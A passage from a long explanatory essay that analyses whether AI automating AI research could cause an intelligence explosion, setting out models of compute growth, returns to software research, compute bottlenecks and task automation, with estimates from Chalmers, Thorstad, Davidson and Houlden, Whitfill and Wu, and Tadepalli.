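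If the breakthrough came late, developers would already have abundant hardware. If it came twenty years after computers became powerful enough to run one strong AI, and computing power had doubled every two years, the same budget would run 1,024 copies. Developers could also use the surplus to run fewer copies faster, as Salamon (2011) emphasized. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. He concluded that an early intelligence explosion would at first go no faster than hardware improved, while a late one could be very sudden, with little warning and little time to make the systems safe.

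The claim that an early explosion would be gradual assumes that the first strong AI uses nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, leaving little for copies. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, undermines this assumption because training a model takes far more compute than running it. In Cotra's medium-horizon case, a computer that finished training in six months could then run about 200 billion copies at 10¹⁶ calculations a second each. If better methods cut the training requirement 100,000-fold without changing the compute needed to run each copy, a computer that finished training in six months could still run about two million copies. An early explosion could therefore be abrupt too.

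Progress since 2010 has also weakened the case that software was the main limit. As Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's model points out, many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. The gains since 2020 have come largely from scaling up, without a change of paradigm. But the abilities AI still lacks may require new ideas.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubted that compute could be used to predict when strong AI would arrive, but he expected such estimates to be too late rather than too early. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Because software progress is uncertain, strong AI could arrive earlier or later than a compute threshold suggests.

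### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute will grow more slowly once spending does. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of twelve factors of ten, and yearly growth in effective compute falls from fivefold to 1.4-fold, the chance of having crossed the threshold would rise by 1.2 percentage points a year instead of 5.8. Growth could fall steeply because efficiency gains might slow at the same time, if researchers need ever more compute for their experiments.

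The study that produced the estimate of a 3.5-fold yearly efficiency gain also modelled this link. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes at a stated success rate. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency follows Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only research input. Under steady growth, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate,

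**growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute**

Here ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. With the paper's estimate of 0.454 for ε and a λ/β of 0.95, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the time horizon.

This proportionality holds only if ε stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose training methods hardly varied with size. A single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for inefficient training. They called the evidence limited because it covered only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

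They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would slip by one year, and one due four years later would slip by four. When Whitfill and colleagues also allowed for the levelling off among larger models, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

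The model assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing without more compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, as halving compute growth then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumed that staff would keep growing at the past rate, and AI systems that could do the same work might multiply much faster.

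The model also assumes that the time horizon has grown steadily alongside compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a break in that trend around 2024, when developers began letting models use more compute on each answer. The formula doesn't include this compute, so it could overstate the effect of slower growth in training compute.

The link between compute and efficiency matters a good deal for the probability of strong AI. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the probability rises by 9.4 percentage points a year under the even spread. Halving the growth rate of compute alone reduces this to 6.7 points, and halving both growth rates reduces it to 4.7. In a July 2026 note, METR researchers, including Whitfill, named slower growth in training compute as one reason progress might slow, but wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration from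 AI's contribution to its own development.

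## When AI does the research: the condition for acceleration

Good predicted an acceleration of this kind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good didn't try to guess what principles the later machines would be based on.

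Good's reasoning establishes one step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself. But Good did not show how large the later steps would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, that successor designs one that is 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine would be more intelligent than its designer, but none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

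### The premise that carries the weight

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split the argument for an intelligence explosion into premises so that a sceptic would have to say which one is false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. He thought a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to prevent this was more likely to stop them than a war or a shortage of resources.

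Chalmers expected AI because he considered the brain a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. Shulman and Bostrom replied that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries.

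The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to increase that intelligence. Simulating a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. Learning algorithms are more promising, because developers can usually improve them or train them for longer.

Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++ only if we assume what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

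The thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, and the thesis could fail after that without affecting the conclusion. The argument works for any ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Programming skill might be one such ability, but an explosion in it would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities improved too.

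At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion, which shows how much that argument depends on the thesis. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher, including at training teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". The parody probably fails because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily train pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would probably shrink the gains. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs evidence that designing AI is different.

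### Evidence for proportional gains

Chalmers offered little such evidence. His main example was the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers suggested that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made an enormous difference to what each could design.

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) raises two objections to the example. First, it comes from the first years of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. Second, it depends on equating intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computing systems, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both objections seem right, so the example gives the thesis little support.

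*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gets when it uses its thinking to acquire a larger, faster or better-designed mind. Its evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in cognition did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort.

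He also pointed out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. This is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation from the human economy. The evolutionary comparison is weaker because it rests on two steps in one lineage, with no agreed scale for measuring them. Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified".

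He also set out opposing cases. If useful results rise only with the logarithm of effort, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gets back about 6.908 units, and investing those too raises the return only to 6.915. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than a single copy would. In an intermediate case, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up world economic growth, and no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress.

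Chalmers's fallback argument is that AI systems could still become faster and more numerous even if they soon reached a limit to their intelligence. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, whether or not it had better ideas. Speed and numbers are also easier to quantify than intelligence, so researchers can replace the proportionality thesis with a condition they can try to measure.

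### From the thesis to a number

Suppose AI systems do all the AI research. The research effort R in Jones's equation is then AI labour, which equals the compute that runs the systems, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast. Putting C × A in place of R gives

**rate of growth of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)**

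With compute fixed, only A changes, and the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β. It was 1 − β when a fixed number of people did the research, so the feedback loop adds λ. Growth accelerates in the sense that matters here, with ever shorter doubling times, only if the exponent is above 1. That requires λ to be larger than β, or

**r = λ/β > 1**

This r is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that researchers duplicate no effort (λ = 1) and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

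| r | β | Growth exponent | First four doublings, in months | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | singular |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | linear |

Four doublings, a 16-fold improvement, take about two and a half years if r is 2, four years if r is 1, and fifteen years if r is 0.5. If r stayed at 2, all the later doublings together would take less than another year.

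Research accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of work. If r is 2, a doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency twice, so there are four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, which the larger workforce does in half the time. If r is 1, the workforce only doubles, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only about 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes longer.

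Duplicated effort slows the acceleration even when r stays the same. With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. Progress still accelerates, but it takes two doublings to speed up as much as it did in one when λ was 1.

The proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1 in this scheme, provided that every generation of AI takes equally long to build. Each system then improves on the last by the same percentage, and growth is exponential. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 "speed explosion" is far more extreme. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' subjective time. Once the researchers are computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. In Jones's terms, β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find and r has no upper limit.

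Yudkowsky illustrated the idea of a threshold with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. If the average had been below the threshold of 1, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky warned against treating this as an argument by analogy. Software research differs because software keeps improving even when r is below 1, but more and more slowly.

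### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same period. λ/β is exactly 1, the threshold, using the central figures from Cunningham and colleagues, and about 2 using the highest estimate of efficiency growth. So the choice of estimate for the rate of algorithmic progress is enough to determine whether the model predicts steady growth or an explosion.

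Besiroglu and colleagues published estimates of the returns to software research in 2024, and two later papers rely heavily on them. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after AI has automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how dramatic the acceleration would be.

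Their model starts when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. "Software" covers every source of AI progress except extra compute, including training data and methods that let a model reason for longer before it answers. Because experiments also need compute, they add a parameter α, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour:

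**r = λ × α / β**

The version without α assumes that labour is the only research input. If α is 0.5, r is half as large.

Davidson and Houlden start from the growth of human research effort in AI and the pace of the resulting software improvements. They adjust their estimate because limited compute constrains experiments and because AI researchers would become more capable over time. The result ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they conclude that there is about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate, at least at first.

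That 60% follows almost directly from the range chosen for r. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. On that scale, about 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. If the lower end were 0.2, the chance of acceleration would be 44%. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers, and the 60% should be read with the same caution.

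Within this range of r, progress could speed up or slow down sharply. If λ × α is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, successive doublings at the median r take 12, 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months, a mild acceleration. At the upper end, they take 12, 7.3, 4.4 and 2.7 months. At the lower end, the second doubling takes almost three years and the third takes eight.

Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1, because the pace would jump when AI takes over the research. The condition determines whether the pace rises or falls after that. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would initially speed up between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every eight months and then started to double every month. If r were 0.8, with λ × α still at 1, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the one before, and progress would slow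 to its old pace after 12 doublings. By then efficiency would have risen about 4,000-fold in roughly three years, instead of eight years at the old pace.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more cautious about the data. It finds some evidence of increasing returns but calls it highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out or misdescribe important relationships. It recommends targeted experiments. One commenter questioned this approach and suggested studying what stops AI from doing the necessary research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. Experiments could help to measure r, but r describes a loop in which AI already does all the research. Measuring it wouldn't show when AI will reach that point, which is the uncertainty the commenter's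 proposal addresses.

### What the record of human research leaves out

Every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research, and there are reasons to think r could be either higher or lower when AI does it.

Human researchers worked with rapidly growing compute, and might have found much less if it had stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could account for to innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The elasticity α makes a similar difference. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as spending on salaries suggests, r is only 0.33 when λ/β is 1 and about 0.7 when λ/β is 2. A median r above 1 therefore requires assuming that compute limits research less than these figures imply, or that AI researchers have some advantage that the human record doesn't include.

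AI systems may have an advantage over human researchers because they could become more capable. AI companies have added people, but they couldn't redesign those people's brains. Jones's equation, in the form used here, counts better software only as more AI labour of the same quality. Developers would probably use the gains in several ways. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Speed and numbers alone would then multiply AI labour by 4,000. Whether the total effect would be more or less than a millionfold increase in labour depends on how much research the more capable systems would do, which nobody has been able to observe yet.

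Human research productivity may also be falling partly because people have to learn more before they can contribute as a field grows. Thorstad grants that AI systems are much better at handling large stocks of knowledge, which would make β lower for them than for people. But he argues that this learning burden explains only a small part of the decline. Easy discoveries run out whether people or AI systems make them.

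Another difficulty is that the research workforce could grow far faster than it has in the past. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, but replacing each researcher with 30 systems that think 30 times as fast would multiply research labour by 900 at once. Past data on λ can't show how well such a workforce would divide its work. A thousand copies of one model might keep producing the same idea, whereas one system that thinks a thousand times as fast can build on each result before starting the next task. Extra speed may therefore be worth more than extra copies, but the usual form of the equation treats them as the same.

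### Objections to a long acceleration

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He argues first that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He also cites an 18-fold fall in the productivity of the research behind Moore's law. He adds that even a modest decline would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

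But falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration. Jones's equation already includes falling productivity whenever β is above 0. If r is 2 and λ is 1, then after ten doublings of efficiency, each further percentage gain requires 32 times as much research as at the start. But there are then 1,024 times as many AI researchers, so progress is 32 times as fast. Thorstad's objection works only if the research needed for each percentage gain grows faster than the AI workforce.

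His own example of Moore's law shows the difference. Chip research implies a λ/β of about 5, well above the threshold, even though it is one of the best-documented cases of falling research productivity. A critic therefore needs the value of r, which evidence of falling productivity doesn't provide. The high ratio doesn't mean that chips could have caused an explosion, because denser chips did not do the research and each new generation needed more expensive factories.

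The objection becomes stronger if β rises over time. Thorstad notes that computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and that some of these may already be close to the best possible performance. He compares intelligence with world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

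Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling of this kind. Each time software efficiency doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, so that it reaches zero when software is as good as it can be. Acceleration stops well before that, when r falls to 1. This happens after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and after half of them if r starts at 2. The median estimate therefore supports a long acceleration only if the ceiling is very far away.

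Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Slow experiments or scarce compute could limit AI research in this way. Yudkowsky would reply that intelligent systems, unlike uranium bricks, look for ways around obstacles. IEET's article adds that a sufficiently clever researcher might replace some slow experiments with quicker ones, although it concedes that nobody can know in advance which. Both replies are plausible for particular obstacles, but neither is a reason to expect AI to overcome all of them.

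The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates heat that engineers struggle to remove. These physical limits count against an intelligence explosion that needs ever better hardware. They count less against one driven by software, because the condition r > 1 already assumes that compute doesn't grow. Chalmers agrees that physics limits how intelligent a system can be, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had brought people close to that limit.

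A different objection is that it is unclear what quantity is growing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent over that period. Anyone who claims this has to explain what "intelligence" means and why that much more of it would bring such great powers. This is a serious problem for forecasts like the one on IEET's site, which describes an explosion to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence without defining a scale.

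The objection is less of a problem for the condition on r. If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, the same chips can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy is more intelligent. Diminishing returns to those copies would show up as a lower λ. The objection applies again to predictions of what the improved systems could do, because r measures gains in efficiency, not how much more intelligent those gains make the systems.

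Thorstad's most general point is that claims of extremely rapid growth in intelligence need exceptionally strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18. Current estimates of r don't provide strong enough evidence for this, since they can't establish that r would stay high for ten doublings in a row. Chalmers's argument needs much less speed, because he allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. With r at exactly 1 and a doubling every year, software would become a thousand times as efficient in ten years at a constant growth rate.

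## Inputs that AI labour may not replace

AI research needs experiments as well as thinking. The condition r = λ × α / β allows for this, but it generously assumes that α, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour, is constant. If α is one third, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies research effort by 10, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by 100, on the same number of chips. Enough extra labour can therefore always make up for a shortage of chips. Many critics of the intelligence explosion doubt this, and expect a laboratory with millions of AI researchers to run short of computers for testing their ideas.

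### A hundred times the labour on the same computers

The substitution elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants the most research for its money will use σ% more compute per worker. Economists usually assume that σ is constant, which leads to this formula:

**R = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

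R is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is labour. The weights of one half make both inputs equally important at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L), which is the constant-α case with α = ½.

Take a laboratory that starts with one unit of each, and hold its compute fixed while its AI labour grows.

| σ | Research effort with 100× labour | With 10,000× labour | With unlimited labour |
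|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

When σ is 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportion. If every idea needs one training run to test it, and the laboratory can do only a hundred runs, then ten thousand ideas are worth no more than a hundred. When σ is high, careful thought can replace a training run. Researchers might predict the result from theory, learn it from a much smaller model, or stop a run early because they know how it will end.

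The threshold is σ = 1. Below it, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. A smaller σ lowers the ceiling and makes extra labour stop helping sooner. Progress continues at the ceiling, but research effort no longer grows, so an acceleration ends in a slowdown if ideas get harder to find.

### Borrowing from manufacturing

Until 2025 nobody had estimated σ for AI research, so the debate relied on figures from other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), researchers at Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end an explosion driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute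 are weighted equally, these estimates imply that unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the labour-to-capital ratio varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by many factors of ten. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer ones, firms adapt how they work to the inputs they have, and σ appears to be closer to 1. AI researchers who think very fast might make such changes in weeks, rather than the years a factory might need.

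The manufacturing figures also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If that is right, better researchers would get far more out of the same computers.

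Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. At the lower end of that range, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 10, compared with 32 if σ is 1. For a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 20 and 316. A shortage of compute would therefore slow an explosion mostly in its later stages. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year with no new hardware.

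The criticism of the manufacturing figures is convincing, but the replacement range has little data behind it. It rests mainly on a judgement, which no one has been able to test, that unlimited AI labour would speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. Assuming a fivefold speed-up instead would bring σ back to about 0.7.

### What the laboratories' own choices suggest

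The first estimate from AI companies themselves came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They put the formula for R into Jones's equation and supposed that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. The number of AI researchers then grows with software efficiency while experimental compute stays fixed. Whether software progress explodes depends on σ:

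| Substitution elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| exactly 1 | λ × α/β > 1 |
| below 1 | β < 0 |

If β is below 0, ideas get easier to find as people find more of them. A team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, even if the team never grew. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so for practical purposes a σ below 1 rules out an explosion.

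Even at exactly 1, the condition is hard to meet. In a later discussion, Whitfill cited a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If α equals labour's share of that spending, 0.41, then λ/β has to exceed 2.4.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do. On that assumption, if companies use much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper, compute must be a good substitute for labour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, and computing prices from what cloud providers charge to rent the chips each company was probably using. Wages came from the accounts of OpenAI and DeepMind where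 possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

They then estimated σ in two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs to research are labour and raw compute, and the estimate is 2.58, so the two replace each other easily. In the second, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

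The same records can support both answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company increases its compute per researcher 1,000-fold. Because 1,000 is 10³, σ is 3. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to a salary, yet each researcher still runs as many as before, so σ is 0.

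The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is less secure than Whitfill and Wu's main estimate implies. Their estimated elasticity of substitution falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only the years from 2020. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but an explosion is possible in their model only if the elasticity is at least 1. The experiment-based estimate stays near or below 0 in every check.

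Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They point out that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest training run should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. That counts against the figure of 2.58. But the data for the other version are worse. No company publishes its experimental compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no real variation in the input they are trying to study. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI's estimate of 10% for final training at the same company in the same year would leave far more than a quarter for experiments.

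### Whether experiments have to be large

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it reserves for them, and Forethought argues that it can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the rest. Both inputs in the formula for R then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is again λ/β > 1, and the shortage of compute no longer affects it.

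This works only if the experiments don't have to grow with the largest models. If a laboratory uses better algorithms to make its frontier model more powerful, it has to test ideas on more powerful models too, and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. So the dispute over σ is largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

Forethought offers historical evidence that extra researchers can compensate for having fewer experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did. This counts against a σ near 0, which would mean that extra staff could not have made up for the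 missing experiments. However, the estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to rule out a moderate slowdown.

However, most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. A laboratory that tested such a change only on a small model could easily underrate it. Small experiments have clearly been useful, since researchers routinely rely on them, but they may work well partly because someone later checks the results at full scale.

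σ may also change as an explosion proceeds. Whitfill raised the possibility that it starts above 1 and then falls below it, in which case growth would take off for a while and then fizzle. A laboratory might, for instance, use its first wave of AI researchers to eliminate wasteful experiments, a saving it can make only once. Estimates from human laboratories could miss this entirely.

### What AI can do and how much of it

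People are another input that AI labour may not replace. The estimates of r assume that AI systems do all the research, but AI systems can currently do only some of the tasks, and the tasks left to people can delay the rest. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, modelled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Tadepalli starts from a weakness in Jones's equation, which measures all researchers on a single scale. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli avoids this by dividing research into many tasks. If AI can't do a task at all, adding more copies won't help with it.

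AI can improve in capability and in efficiency. Capability here means the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency means how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A model that writes better code with the same compute therefore counts as more efficient, but capability rises only when AI takes on a task that people previously had to do.

The number of human researchers and the number of chips that run AI researchers both stay fixed, and the developer divides them among the tasks to produce the most research. σ is a measure of how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, the value in an Epoch AI model of automation's effect on the economy. The table applies his formula to a laboratory whose human researchers alone would produce 1 unit of research.

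| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour raises research only about sixfold. The human researchers can concentrate on the other half of the work, which doubles their effort on each remaining task, and abundant results from the automated half help somewhat further. After that, the human tasks hold everything back. In general,

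**ceiling = human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))**

In the column where AI labour equals human labour, raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 99% brings no gain, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. The laboratory still has only twice its original labour, however it divides the work.

### Why both have to improve

Now let the level of technology, A, rise as research accumulates. Suppose that a 1% rise in A makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ%. Tadepalli shows that a self-sustaining acceleration requires both

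**efficiency returns = λ × η / β > 1**

**capability returns = λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1**

The efficiency returns are measured like r, but on the cost of running AI instead of training it. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. A smaller σ makes this condition harder to meet, because the human tasks then hold research back more.

In the long run, the lower of the two numbers determines the pace of research. Suppose the efficiency returns are 3 and the capability returns are 0.5. AI labour soon becomes so plentiful that more of it hardly matters, and research grows only as fast as the ceiling, which rises too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty of ideas. If the numbers are reversed, AI learns to do more and more tasks, but there are too few extra AI researchers to do them.

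In this model, people always do some of the work. Each advance automates some of the tasks that only people could do, so the share left to them keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it. An explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough. The model's conditions for an explosion are easier to test than those of earlier models, which assumed full automation, because researchers can try to measure how fast AI is taking over tasks now.

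### Filling in the numbers

Tadepalli estimated the two returns from six inputs. The growth rates in the table are continuously compounded, with the yearly multiple in brackets.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency at a fixed task | 92% (2.5×) | 42–202% (1.5–7.5×) |
| Growth in research staff | 86% (2.4×) | 64–115% (1.9–3.2×) |
| Growth in METR's time horizon | 193% (6.9×) | 157–236% (4.8–10.6×) |
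| Share of that growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% |
| How fast work thins out as tasks get longer (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

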